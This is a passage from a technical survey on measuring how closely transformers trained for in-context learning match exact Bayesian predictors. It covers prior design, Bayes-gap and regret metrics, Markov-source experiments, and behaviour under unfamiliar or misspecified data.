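
### Finite or continuous, independent or shared

With a finite prior, the experimenter can compute an exact baseline for any likelihood that a computer can evaluate, and can inspect the posterior weight of every latent. A continuous prior gives every sequence a new latent, so a network cannot succeed by memorizing the answers. With a finite pool of latents drawn from a continuous prior, the experimenter can compare the network with the Bayesian predictors for both the pool and the continuous prior, as long as the pool is small enough for the two to differ. A later section describes how networks move from one predictor to the other as the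 pool grows.

If the prior treats the rows of a Markov chain's transition matrix as independent, the baseline is simple, but observations of one row give no information about the others. A chain of order 5 on three symbols has 243 rows, and in a short context most of them have few observations or none. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore also use a hierarchical prior, which centres the row for a long combination of symbols on the row for its shorter ending. Observations of a common ending then help predict what follows a rare combination, but the posterior mean no longer has a simple closed form. Feder and Urbanke, whose sources also share structure between rows, evaluate their Bayesian predictor by numerical integration.

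### Mixing families

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on unions of several function families, so the networks had to infer the family as well as the function. The baseline therefore needs a posterior over families as well. The posterior probability of a family $F$ is proportional to $p(F)\,p(D \mid F)$, where $p(D \mid F)$ is the likelihood of the context $D$ averaged over the functions in the family. The baseline's prediction is the average of the families' predictions, weighted by these probabilities.

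The family probabilities $p(F)$ should be chosen explicitly. If all functions are equally likely instead, the 101 sines discussed earlier get only 0.98% of the prior, and the 10,201 lines get the rest. Halving the spacing of the grid of lines would reduce the sines' share to 0.25%, even though the sines are unchanged. A small share also means that training does little to correct errors on the sines. If a network never learns them and incurs 1 extra nat of loss per output whenever one appears, its average loss rises by only 0.01 nats.

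The remedy is to draw the family first and then a function within it. Feder and Urbanke do this in their pooled experiment, giving each of three families probability 1/3. A uniform prior over functions is still reasonable for studying how networks handle rare families, but the imbalance should then be deliberate.

### Noise and context length

Noise keeps the posterior uncertain for longer, and a baseline tests little without that uncertainty. In the one-dimensional regression example, raising the noise variance from 0.25 to 1 changes the pool's estimate from 0.96 to 0.46 and the ridge estimate from 0.40 to 0.25. With a variance of 0.01, the pool gives almost exactly 1 and ridge regression gives 0.495, so the data leave little uncertainty under each prior. With no noise, a single example identifies a vector in a finite pool. Pathak and colleagues left the posterior mean out of their noiseless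 plots because its error was several orders of magnitude below that of the learned methods.

A network that predicts a full distribution over continuous outputs often needs a fixed set of bins. The regression task in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* has 3 dimensions, a noise variance of 0.25 and 41 bins between −5 and 5. The paper states that more than 99.9% of the predictive probability lies inside this range, but with these settings about 1.5% of outputs fall outside it. The baseline has to use the same bins as the network and treat outputs outside the range the same way.

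The context should be long enough for the posterior to change substantially. In 8-dimensional regression with a normal prior, four examples give no information about at least four directions, and the posterior in those directions still equals the prior. Raventós and colleagues use up to 16 examples, which covers both this early stage and the later one where the data outweigh the prior. A finite pool of vectors needs fewer examples. With the settings of Pathak and colleagues and a noise variance of 1, one example raises the log-odds of the true vector over an orthogonal one by 20 nats on average, so a few examples usually single out one vector among 30. Variable-order chains need far more data because rare endings take a long time to recur, and Zhou and colleagues use contexts of 1,536 symbols.

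Very long contexts can hide errors if the experimenter reports only an average over positions, because most positions come after the posterior has settled, when even a predictor with the wrong prior may do well.

### How the prior's shape sets the speed of learning

For a finite prior, a short argument limits the total cost of not knowing the latent. The probability of the context is a sum over latents, and the true latent $z^*$ contributes one of the terms. The sum is therefore at least $p(z^*)\,p(D \mid z^*)$. Taking negative logarithms gives

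$$-\log p(D) \le -\log p(D \mid z^*) + \log \frac{1}{p(z^*)}$$

The left side is the baseline's total loss over the context, and the first term on the right is the loss of a predictor that knows the latent. Their difference cannot exceed $\log 1/p(z^*)$, however long the context. For a sine in the pool above, this limit is 9.2 nats if all functions are equally likely and 5.3 nats if the two families are equally likely. For a line, the same change in prior raises the limit only slightly, from 9.2 to 9.9 nats.

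Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a related result that also covers continuous latents and dependent data. They measure how different the data distributions of the latents favoured by the posterior are from the true one, per example. After $T$ examples, their limit on the expected difference has a term proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(z^*)}$$

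where $\pi(z^*)$ is the prior density at the true latent. A second term, of order $(\log T)/T$, hardly depends on the prior. The posterior can therefore take longer to concentrate if the true latent lies where the prior density is low. The prior's influence is greatest in short contexts, since the second term shrinks more slowly.

The theorem implies that heavy-tailed priors are better for unusual latents. The next table compares $\log 1/\pi(z^*)$ for a standard normal prior and a Student $t$ prior with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to unit variance.

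| True latent | Normal prior | Student $t$ prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 6.97 |

The heavy-tailed prior is worse at moderate distances and much better at large ones. Azizian and Hasan found a similar pattern in transformers trained on linear regression with an unlimited supply of latents. Networks trained on lighter-tailed priors did best on test latents near the centre, while those with heavier-tailed priors did best after a large shift. The match is encouraging, but the theorem only gives an upper limit on the error and concerns the exact Bayesian predictor.

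Heavy tails also make it harder to train on a small set of latents. Extreme latents are rare, so a small training set contains few of them, and the theoretical upper bound on the gap between training error and error on new latents increases. In the regression experiment, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage when there were few training latents. Dependence within sequences makes a shortage of latents more harmful. For random processes with long memory, cutting the number of training latents from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when the dependence was strong and barely changed it when the dependence was weak.

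### When the reference comes from sampling

Many standard statistical models have no closed-form posterior and too many latents to list. The usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces a long series of correlated samples whose distribution gradually approaches the posterior. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) studies three such cases: generalised linear models, factor analysis and mixtures of normal distributions. Its network reads a dataset and generates samples of the latent. The paper finds these very similar to samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an MCMC method that uses gradients to move efficiently.

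Approximating the posterior by sampling allows models closer to those that statisticians use, but it adds error to the reference. For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, the exact probability of heads after heads, heads, tails is 0.60, and the posterior standard deviation of the bias is 0.2. An estimate of that probability from 1,000 independent posterior samples has a standard error of 0.006 and an expected KL divergence from the exact prediction of about $8 \times 10^{-5}$ nats. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* reports an average divergence of $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ nats between its transformer and the exact posterior for hidden Markov models. Sampling error like that in the coin example would be nearly as large as the divergence being measured, and the error is larger still with MCMC because its samples are correlated.

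More samples reduce this kind of error, but they don't help much if the sampler misses part of the posterior. In a mixture of five normal distributions with interchangeable components, relabelling the components leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the posterior has 120 equivalent regions, and a sampler may explore only one of them. A network that correctly covered all 120 would then appear inaccurate when compared with the reference.

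Without an exact baseline, the experimenter also loses a way to catch mistakes in the code. If a network beats an exact baseline on average, there must be a mistake, but a network that beats a sampled reference may really be better. Reuter and colleagues can show that their network agrees with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but agreement alone doesn't show which of the two is closer to the posterior when they differ.

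The experimenter can still apply the calibration tests on simulated data to both the network and the sampler. Linear regression with normal noise is a special case of the generalised linear model, and its exact posterior is available when the prior is normal and the noise variance is known. Testing on this case first gives a direct estimate of the sampler's error, although the error may be larger on harder posteriors.

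## Measuring how close a trained network comes to the baseline

An exact baseline and a trained network both make predictions from a context, so an experimenter can give them the same sequences and compare their predictions. The network's weights stay fixed during the test. The experimenter generates each test sequence from a new latent drawn from the training prior, using a stream of random numbers that training did not use.

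### Scoring both on the same sequences

For the coin with biases 0.2 and 0.8, a sequence of 257 flips allows 256 scored predictions, one after each flip except the last. For each prediction, the experimenter subtracts the baseline's loss on the next flip from the network's. Averaging these differences over many sequences, separately for each context length, shows where in the sequence the network falls short of the baseline. Summing them within each sequence and then averaging over sequences gives the network's average total excess loss over the whole context.

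Scoring the network and the baseline on the same sequences removes most of the noise from the comparison. Once the bias is clear, the loss on a flip is 0.32 bits if it lands the likely way and 2.32 bits if it doesn't, so chance alone makes the total loss vary between sequences with a standard deviation of about 13 bits. If the network were scored on one set of 4,096 sequences and the baseline on another, the difference between their average losses would have a standard error of about 0.28 bits. Feder and Urbanke scored both on the same 4,096 sequences, so the chance variation cancelled in the difference, and their standard error was 0.0013 bits. Matching that with separate sets would take more than 40,000 times as many sequences.

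The standard error must be calculated from the variation between sequences, because predictions within a sequence share a latent variable and are not independent. This standard error reflects only the choice of test sequences. Training with a different random seed can produce a noticeably different network, and measuring that variation requires repeated training runs.

### Regret and the Bayes gap

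Regret is a predictor's expected extra loss compared with one that knows the latent. If $D_t$ is the first $t$ observations and $q$ the predictor, the regret is

$$r_q(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,D_t}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid z, D_t)\,\big\|\,q(\cdot \mid D_t)\big)\right]$$

Even the baseline has positive regret, because it has to infer the latent from the context. The Bayes gap is the network's regret minus the baseline's:

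$$\Delta(t) = r_{\text{network}}(t) - r_{\text{baseline}}(t)$$

The loss of the predictor that knows the latent cancels, so the gap is simply the difference between the two expected losses.

In the earlier example of the two-bias coin after heads, heads, tails, the baseline has an expected loss of 0.904 bits. A predictor that knows the bias has an expected loss of 0.722 bits, so the baseline's regret is 0.182 bits. The network that predicts 0.60 instead of 0.68 has a regret of 0.202 bits, of which 0.020 bits are its Bayes gap. The other 0.182 bits, nine tenths of its regret, come from having seen only three flips, and no amount of training would remove them.

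When the latents come from the training prior, the gap cannot be negative, because it equals the average KL divergence from the baseline to the network. This equality holds only if the next output follows the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over latents. If the experimenter fixes the latent, the next output follows that latent's own distribution, and the network may do better than the baseline. Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the first three flips are heads, heads, tails. The network's expected loss on the next flip is 1.205 bits and the baseline's is 1.426, because the network's error brings its prediction closer to the true bias. With a bias of 0.8, the losses are 0.854 and 0.774 bits. The differences are −0.221 and +0.080 bits, and weighting them by the posterior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.020 bits again.

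The same thing happened in one of Feder and Urbanke's experiments. They trained a two-layer network on an equal mixture of three families and summed the gap, the network's loss minus the baseline's, over the first four predictions. The network's loss was 0.027 bits lower than the baseline's on one family, with a standard error of 0.009, and 0.105 bits higher on another. Averaged over all three families, it was 0.034 bits higher. A network that gives slightly too much weight to one family would produce this pattern. The negative gap on one family is therefore no reason to suspect the baseline, although a clearly negative average over the whole prior would be.

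### Loss, KL divergence or squared difference

The difference in loss is the easiest measure to compute, since it needs only the probability that each predictor gave to the output that occurred. The KL divergence compares the two full distributions, so it doesn't depend on which output comes next and is much less noisy. For the two-bias coin, Feder and Urbanke measured a total loss difference of 0.0017 bits over 256 predictions, with a standard error of 0.0013, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Their average KL divergence, multiplied by 256, is 0.0024 bits with a standard error of 0.00005. The two estimates agree, but the second is about 25 times as precise. For the coin with a uniform prior, the loss difference was slightly negative, at −0.0002 ± 0.0014 bits.

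Only the divergence from the baseline to the network, not the reverse, equals the Bayes gap, and even this equality fails once the latent is fixed. In the example above, the divergence between 0.68 and 0.60 is 0.020 bits whatever the bias, while the loss difference is −0.221 or +0.080 bits, depending on the bias. The divergence still measures how far apart the predictions are, but the loss difference is needed to tell which did better.

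The mean squared difference suits networks that output a single number and are trained with squared error. For these networks, the average squared distance from the posterior mean equals the Bayes gap in squared error. If both predictions are normal distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence between them is the squared difference divided by $2\sigma^2$. For example, when $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, a squared difference of 0.01 corresponds to 0.02 nats.

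Squared differences between probabilities can be misleading. If the network predicts 0.60 when the baseline predicts 0.68, or 0.10 when the baseline predicts 0.02, the squared difference is 0.0064 in both cases, but the KL divergences are 0.020 and 0.074 bits. Comparing only the means of continuous predictions can hide even larger errors. If the weight in a regression is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the first output at $x = 1$ will be near one of those values, and the baseline's mean prediction is 0. A network that predicted a narrow normal distribution around 0 would match that mean exactly but have a very large loss.

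### What training can and cannot reduce

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, build their theory on a split of the squared error. Let $f(x)$ be the true function's value at a new input, $M$ the network's prediction and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ the posterior mean. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - M)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid D)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

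To see why, write $f(x) - M$ as $(f(x) - M_{\text{Bayes}}) + (M_{\text{Bayes}} - M)$ and square it. Given the context, the first bracket averages to zero, so the cross term disappears.

The same Bayes gap can matter much more in a long context than in a short one. In the earlier one-dimensional regression, with a standard normal prior and a noise variance of 0.25, the weight has a posterior mean of 0.4 and a posterior variance of 0.2 after the single example $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$. A network that then predicts 0.5 at $x = 1$ has an expected squared error of 0.21, of which the Bayes gap is 0.01, or 5%. After ten examples at $x = 1$, the posterior variance is 0.024, and a gap of 0.01 would make up 29% of the expected squared error.

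A network's expected squared error is the sum of the Bayes gap and the posterior variance, a classical identity that holds for any network. Better training can reduce only the Bayes gap. More examples in the context can reduce the posterior variance and, on average, never increase it. For log loss, regret splits similarly into the Bayes gap and the baseline's own regret.

Wakayama and Suzuki go on to prove an upper bound on the Bayes gap, but only for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. If such a network has $m$ learned features and trains on $N$ sequences with $p$ examples each, the bound has the form

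$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

without constants and logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in one example and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the posterior mean depends on the context. More features make the first term smaller but the second one larger, unless there is more training data to go with them.

Wakayama and Suzuki compared the bound with the gaps of ordinary GPT-2-style transformers trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions. A fitted formula that depended on both $N$ and $p$ explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only $N$ or only $p$ explained 3% and 2%, respectively. They regard this as support for the general trend but not for the exact exponents. In the same experiment, they also compared the network with a second reference, a Bayesian predictor that is told whether the function is linear or nonlinear.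 With a few examples in the context, the network's error was already close to that predictor's, so the lack of this information soon added very little error.

### Early comparisons

Researchers were measuring how far networks were from Bayesian predictors before in-context learning was studied in its present form. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step, on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In a bandit task, the network repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average rewards. For prediction, they summed the KL divergence over 20 steps and averaged the total over 500 sequences. For bandits, they compared rewards instead, because equally good policies can choose different actions. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the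 optimal ones on both measures. Checkpoints saved during training showed that the networks came close to the optimum earlier in training for some parts of the sequence than for others.

Müller and colleagues tested PFNs on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions that give the outputs at any set of inputs a joint normal distribution. When the settings are fixed, the posterior predictive distribution has a closed form, and the PFN's means and confidence intervals nearly matched the exact ones. There is no closed form when the settings are unknown, so the distance from the optimum is also unknown. The average loss can still rank the methods, because the optimum is the same for all of them. The PFN had a lower loss than both standard approximations and was more than 200 times as fast.

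Panwar and colleagues studied mixtures of function families. Their clearest case mixes two families of linear functions in ten dimensions. The first weight is 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine weights are random. The network's squared error matched that of the exact posterior mean at every context length. Panwar and colleagues also recovered the network's implied weights by solving for them from its predictions at 20 new inputs. These weights were almost identical to the posterior mean, which is stronger evidence of a match than similar error curves. For harder families they had to rely on MCMC or good conventional methods as the baseline, so agreement there is weaker evidence. They also found networks that departed from the Bayesian predictor for their training tasks, which a later section discusses.

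Grau-Moya and colleagues found that their largest transformers matched context-tree weighting at the training length of 256 symbols, where their largest LSTMs also came close. At 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. A small gap at the tested context lengths therefore may not hold at longer ones.

### Markov sources with shared structure

Most of these comparisons used processes where the network has to infer only a few quantities. Feder and Urbanke wanted sources whose parts are related, so that observations in one part of the sequence help predict another. All their sources except the coins are first-order Markov chains, and every sequence has new parameters.

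In the product source, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of coordinates with 8 values each, and the two coordinates follow independent Markov chains. The encoding, which is the table that assigns symbols to pairs, is the same in every sequence, so a network can learn it during training. The hidden-encoding source has 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of coordinates, one with 2 values and the other with 8. It shuffles the encoding for every sequence.

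The other two chains have 64 symbols and no coordinates. In the uniform-base source, the rows of the transition matrix share only a "depth", which controls how strongly each row concentrates on a few symbols. In the shared-base source, every row is also a distorted copy of one unknown distribution in which some symbols are much more common than others, so what follows one symbol is evidence about what follows all the others. The pooled source picks the known product, the uniform base or the shared base at random for each sequence.

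The next table gives the largest gap, in bits per symbol, at any tested context length and setting. Where an entry has two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Source | Unknown in each sequence | Two layers | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, known encoding | Two transition matrices | 0.124 | 0.044, 0.049 (four layers) |
| Product, hidden encoding | Encoding and two matrices | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.025, 0.022 (eight layers) |
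| Uniform base | Depth and 64 rows | 0.087 | 0.037, 0.041 (four layers) |
| Shared base | Common distribution, depth and 64 rows | 0.217, 0.220 | 0.007, 0.005 (eight layers, up to 64 symbols) |
| Pooled, up to four symbols | Family and its parameters | 0.020, 0.019 | 0.008, 0.007 (four layers) |

On the coins, two layers were enough for the network to gain as much from the right prior as the baseline does. Feder and Urbanke also measured how many symbols each predictor needs to reduce its regret to a given level on the product source with a known encoding. In six of twelve comparisons, the network and the baseline reached the target at the same tested length. In the other six, they reached it at adjacent tested lengths, which differ by about 20%.

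For all but the shortest contexts, the baseline for the shared-base source is a sampling estimate with a numerical error of up to about 0.002 bits. Some of the eight-layer networks' measured gaps from the baseline are no larger than this error, so the true gaps may be zero.

### The hidden encoding and the need for a second reference

The hidden encoding is the hardest of these tests to interpret from the gap alone. A network that ignores the coordinates has to learn a 16 × 16 transition matrix with 240 free probabilities, whereas the two smaller matrices have only 58 in total. But to use the smaller matrices, the network must infer from the sequence which symbols share a coordinate. The baseline does this by summing over all 259,459,200 distinct encodings, with a closed form for the matrices under each one.

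Feder and Urbanke added a weaker Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 symbols as an ordinary Markov chain with independent rows, and so predicts from transition counts alone. After 1,024 symbols its regret was 0.124 bits, compared with 0.038 for the full baseline. Using the structure therefore reduces regret by 0.086 bits at that length. The last column of the table below gives the share of this reduction that each network achieved.

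| Network | Training sequences | Regret, two runs | Share of the structure's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 | −22%, −11% |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 | −5%, 5% |
| Four layers | 6.4 million | 0.109, 0.075 | 17%, 57% |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 | 20%, 79% |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040, 0.040 | 97%, 98% |

The two-layer networks in the first row did worse than a predictor that only counts transitions, so their loss gives no evidence that they used the source's structure. This would have been easy to miss from their Bayes gap alone, which is only about 0.1 bits on a source where a uniform guess has a loss of 4 bits per symbol. A comparison with an exact baseline should therefore include a weaker Bayesian predictor that lacks only the knowledge under test. A network that performs as well as this weaker predictor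 may still be using a different method.

A Bayesian predictor that knows the encoding is another useful reference. After 1,024 symbols, its regret was 0.0373 bits and the baseline's was 0.0378, so by then the baseline had almost nothing left to learn about the encoding. Over the whole sequence, not knowing the encoding added 27.5 bits to the baseline's total loss, close to the limit of 27.95 bits for a finite prior, which is $\log_2$ of the number of encodings. The eight-layer networks lost a further 9.6 and 8.5 bits in total, and the two-layer networks with less training lost more than 100 bits beyond the baseline.

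The gaps at 1,024 symbols also understate the eight-layer networks' error at shorter contexts. At 256 symbols the gaps were 0.025 and 0.022 bits, about ten times as large as at 1,024, so testing only the longest context would have missed most of the remaining error.

The experiment doesn't establish that the task needs eight layers, because size, training and schedule changed together, as Feder and Urbanke acknowledge. Compared with the two-layer networks in the first row, the eight-layer networks were four times as wide, had about 48 times as many parameters, and trained on four times as many sequences with a different learning-rate schedule. The intermediate networks separate these factors only partly. With 6.4 million sequences for both sizes, going from two layers to four lowered the regret by 0.034 and 0.058 bits in the two runs, while giving the two-layer networks four times as much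 training lowered it by only about 0.014 bits. Size therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training, but the effect of depth remains unclear because the four-layer networks were also wider. Random variation between runs was also large. The two four-layer networks with the longer training had different random seeds and ended with regrets of 0.107 and 0.056 bits, a difference far larger than the standard errors of about 0.001.

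## Predicting behaviour on data unlike the training data

The test sequences so far have come from the training prior. A network that predicts them well may have learned the posterior predictive distribution or some other rule that agrees with it on familiar data. Tests on unfamiliar data can show which, because Bayes' rule also gives predictions for contexts that almost never occur in training, and other rules often give different ones.

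The experimenter keeps the training prior in the baseline, draws test contexts from a different process, and gives the same contexts to the baseline and the network. Neither receives any signal that the source has changed, and the baseline still computes its predictions as if one of the training latents had generated the data.

On data unlike the training data, the baseline is no longer the best possible predictor. A network can have a lower loss than the baseline even when the code is correct, so the relevant measure is how close the network's predictions are to the baseline's. The baseline is also defined only if the posterior exists. With normally distributed noise, every function gives every output a positive density, so a prior over step functions has a posterior even when the data come from a straight line. Without noise, the posterior is undefined if even one output fits none of the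 functions, because they all have zero likelihood.

### Three unfamiliar curves

Müller and colleagues applied this procedure to the priors over steps, sines and lines described earlier. In the first experiment, they gave a network trained only on step functions points from a straight line. Its prediction was nevertheless a smooth slope, as was the exact posterior predictive mean.

To see why, suppose a small version of the prior contains three functions, which jump from 0 to 0.2 at $x = 0.3$, $0.5$ and $0.7$. They are equally likely, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The context has four points on the line $y = 0.2x$, at $x = 0.2$, $0.4$, $0.6$ and $0.8$. The three functions have total squared errors of 0.024, 0.016 and 0.024. Multiplying these by −50 gives log-likelihoods of −1.2, −0.8 and −1.2 (without the shared constant), and exponentiating and normalising gives posterior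 weights of 0.286, 0.427 and 0.286.

| Input | Jump at 0.3 | Jump at 0.5 | Jump at 0.7 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average rises in steps that roughly follow the line. With a hundred possible positions instead of three, the steps would be too small to see.

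The staircase depends on the posterior being uncertain, so more data from the line make this prediction less like a line. With ten points at each of the four inputs, again exactly on the line, the log-likelihoods are ten times as large and the middle function has a weight of 0.965. The two middle values in the last column become 0.004 and 0.196, so the prediction is almost a single jump at 0.5.

In the second experiment, the network saw sines with one frequency and one amplitude but different offsets, and the test data came from a sine of another frequency. Both the network and the baseline predicted a nearly flat line. An average of sines with the same frequency is itself a sine with that frequency, so for any posterior weights the mean prediction has the form

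$$0.2\,r\,\sin(3\pi x + \varphi), \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

The baseline can only adjust an offset $\varphi$ and shrink the wave, so it cannot reproduce the test curve. If the data leave all offsets about equally probable, $r$ is close to zero.

The frequencies in the paper's formulas do not quite have this effect. For a test curve $0.2\sin(2\pi x)$, the offset $3\pi/2$ fits clearly better than the others, and ten evenly spaced, noiseless points are enough to raise $r$ to 0.95. If the training sines complete three whole waves between 0 and 1 and the test curve completes two, every offset fits the same ten points equally well and the prediction is exactly flat. The plotted experiment may have used different frequencies from the printed ones, or very few points. These details affect whether the prediction is flat, but not whether the network agrees with the baseline.

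In the third experiment, a network trained on a mixture of sines and sloped lines was tested on a sine with a slight slope. No function in the prior has this shape, but both the network and the baseline predicted a sloped sine. If the posterior gives weight $w$ to a sine and $1-w$ to a line, the mean prediction is $w$ times the sine plus $1-w$ times the line. This has the right general shape, but both the wave and the slope are too small.

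This also works only while both families keep some posterior weight. For the curve $0.2\sin(3\pi x) + 0.3(x - 0.5)$, the matching sine has a mean squared error of 0.0075 and the best line has 0.0182. The difference favours the sine by 0.53 nats per example. After twenty examples the odds are about 44,000 to 1, and the slope disappears from the prediction. Müller and colleagues also found that the exact posterior loses the sloped sine as the context grows. Their network kept it, and a later section discusses this departure from the baseline.

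The evidence in all three cases is mostly visual. Müller and colleagues plot the mean predictions of the network and the baseline for individual contexts, but do not report average distances between the two over many test curves. For the sloped sine, they also compared networks with different amounts of training and found that more training brought the networks closer to the exact posterior, with diminishing returns.

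### The dispute over combined functions

Müller and colleagues present their sloped-sine result as one that earlier researchers had thought impossible. They refer to *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023), which trained a transformer on about a billion sequences, half from lines through the origin and half from cosines. The transformer predicted both families well, but its predictions for sums of the two were reasonable only when one family dominated, and were erratic when both contributed substantially.

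The two experiments differ in several ways that matter to a Bayesian predictor:

| | Yadlowsky and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waves | Random amplitude and frequency | Fixed amplitude and frequency, random offset |
| Noise in the main results | None | Standard deviation 0.1 |
| Test curves | Sums with a range of weights | Sines with a slight slope |
| Reference | Networks trained on one family | Exact posterior predictive distribution |

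Without noise, a few points from the sum of a line and a cosine have zero probability under the training process. The posterior is therefore undefined, and training does not favour any one prediction over another, so erratic predictions are unsurprising.

Yadlowsky and colleagues mention similar results with noise. A posterior would then exist, but it would not have helped much. For the curve $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi x)$ with their standard normal inputs, the best line has a mean squared error of 0.125 and the best cosine 0.25. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the line gains an average of 6.25 nats per example over the cosine, so an exact Bayesian predictor would settle on the line almost at once. It would also have missed the combination, though it would have predicted a straight line rather than an erratic curve.

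The papers are therefore compatible. Yadlowsky and colleagues showed that a transformer trained on two families of functions does not acquire a general ability to add functions from them. Müller and colleagues showed that averaging over a posterior can produce predictions that look like such sums while the data leave both families plausible. The 2023 paper includes an example of this averaging, in which a network trained on linear functions with either 2 or 20 non-zero weights was tested on a function with about 4. Its predictions fell between those of two networks that were each trained on only one of the two kinds.

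Training on sums is a more reliable way to get a transformer to predict sums accurately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained two transformers on $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$ and $\cos 2x$, each wave with a random amplitude. They added $\sin 3x$ to the first model's training data and sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$ to the second's. With 31 to 40 examples in the context, the average squared error on combinations of the four waves was 0.049 for the first model and 0.0015 for the second.

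The prior explains part of this improvement, since the second network's training included one of the tested combinations. But the error on combinations of $\cos x$ and $\cos 2x$ also fell, from 0.0078 to 0.0009. Those combinations were in neither training set, and with noiseless examples the training prior gives them zero probability, so that gain must come from the network and how it learns.

### Mixtures that the posterior does not use

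The posterior may give no weight to a mixture of latents that would fit the data perfectly. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with steps that can go up or down and test data that go up and then down.

Suppose the data are 0 for the first third of the inputs, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the last. One step function rises from −0.5 to 0.5 after the first third, and another falls from 0.5 to −0.5 after the second. The average of the two matches the data, but each function alone is wrong by 0.5 on two thirds of the inputs. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this puts its log-likelihood 8.3 nats per example below that of the true curve. A step from 0 to 0.25 after the first third falls only 2.1 nats per example short, as does its mirror image, a step from 0.25 to 0 after the second third. If the posterior divides its weight equally between these two, the prediction is 0.125, then 0.25,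 then 0.125, which is much flatter than the data. Müller and colleagues report a similarly flattened prediction from both the exact posterior and the network. More data don't help, because they further reduce the posterior weight on the two functions whose average is correct.

The posterior scores each latent separately on all the data and never scores an average. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, describes Bayesian model averaging as "soft model selection" because it assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data and averages only while the data are too limited to identify which one. His example has three overlapping circles and a class of points that lie inside at least two of them. An equal vote of the three circles classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging shifts its weight to whichever circle fits slightly better, and its accuracy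 falls as the training set grows. Minka proposes treating the combinations as hypotheses. For the curve that goes up and down, this means adding functions with two steps to the prior.

### A coin outside the prior

A prior is misspecified if none of its latents matches the true distribution of the data. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the latents with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, so it becomes confident even though every latent is wrong.

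Müller and colleagues use a coin whose bias is 0.3 or 0.6 with equal prior probability, and test the baseline on a fair coin. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the posterior odds in favour of 0.6 are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{h}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{t} = 2^{h}\left(\frac{4}{7}\right)^{t}$$

One head and one tail together multiply the odds of the bias 0.6 over the bias 0.3 by 8/7. Ten flips with equal numbers of heads and tails give odds of $(8/7)^5 = 1.95$, and a hundred give $(8/7)^{50} = 794$. The predicted probability of heads is 0.3 plus 0.3 times the posterior weight of the bias 0.6.

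| Balanced flips | Weight of 0.6 | Predicted probability of heads | Expected extra loss on a fair coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.661 | 0.498 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.029 |

The near-perfect prediction after ten flips is a coincidence. The prediction starts at 0.45 and passes 0.5 as it moves towards 0.6, the bias closer to a fair coin in KL divergence (0.020 nats, against 0.087 for 0.3). After a hundred flips, the prediction is worse than it was with no data.

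Real sequences of fair flips rarely have equal numbers of heads and tails. Averaged over all possible outcomes, as in the plot by Müller and colleagues, the prediction is 0.480 after ten flips and 0.554 after a hundred. The average after a hundred flips is below 0.6 because about 14% of sequences have 44 heads or fewer, and the posterior then gives more weight to 0.3.

When a model allows only coin biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and the coin is fair, chance alone decides which bias the posterior favours, because a fair coin is equally far from both. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) works through this case. The posterior odds are 4 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. In 37% of sequences of a hundred fair flips, the two counts differ by at least ten, and the posterior favours one of the two equally wrong biases by at least a million to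 one.

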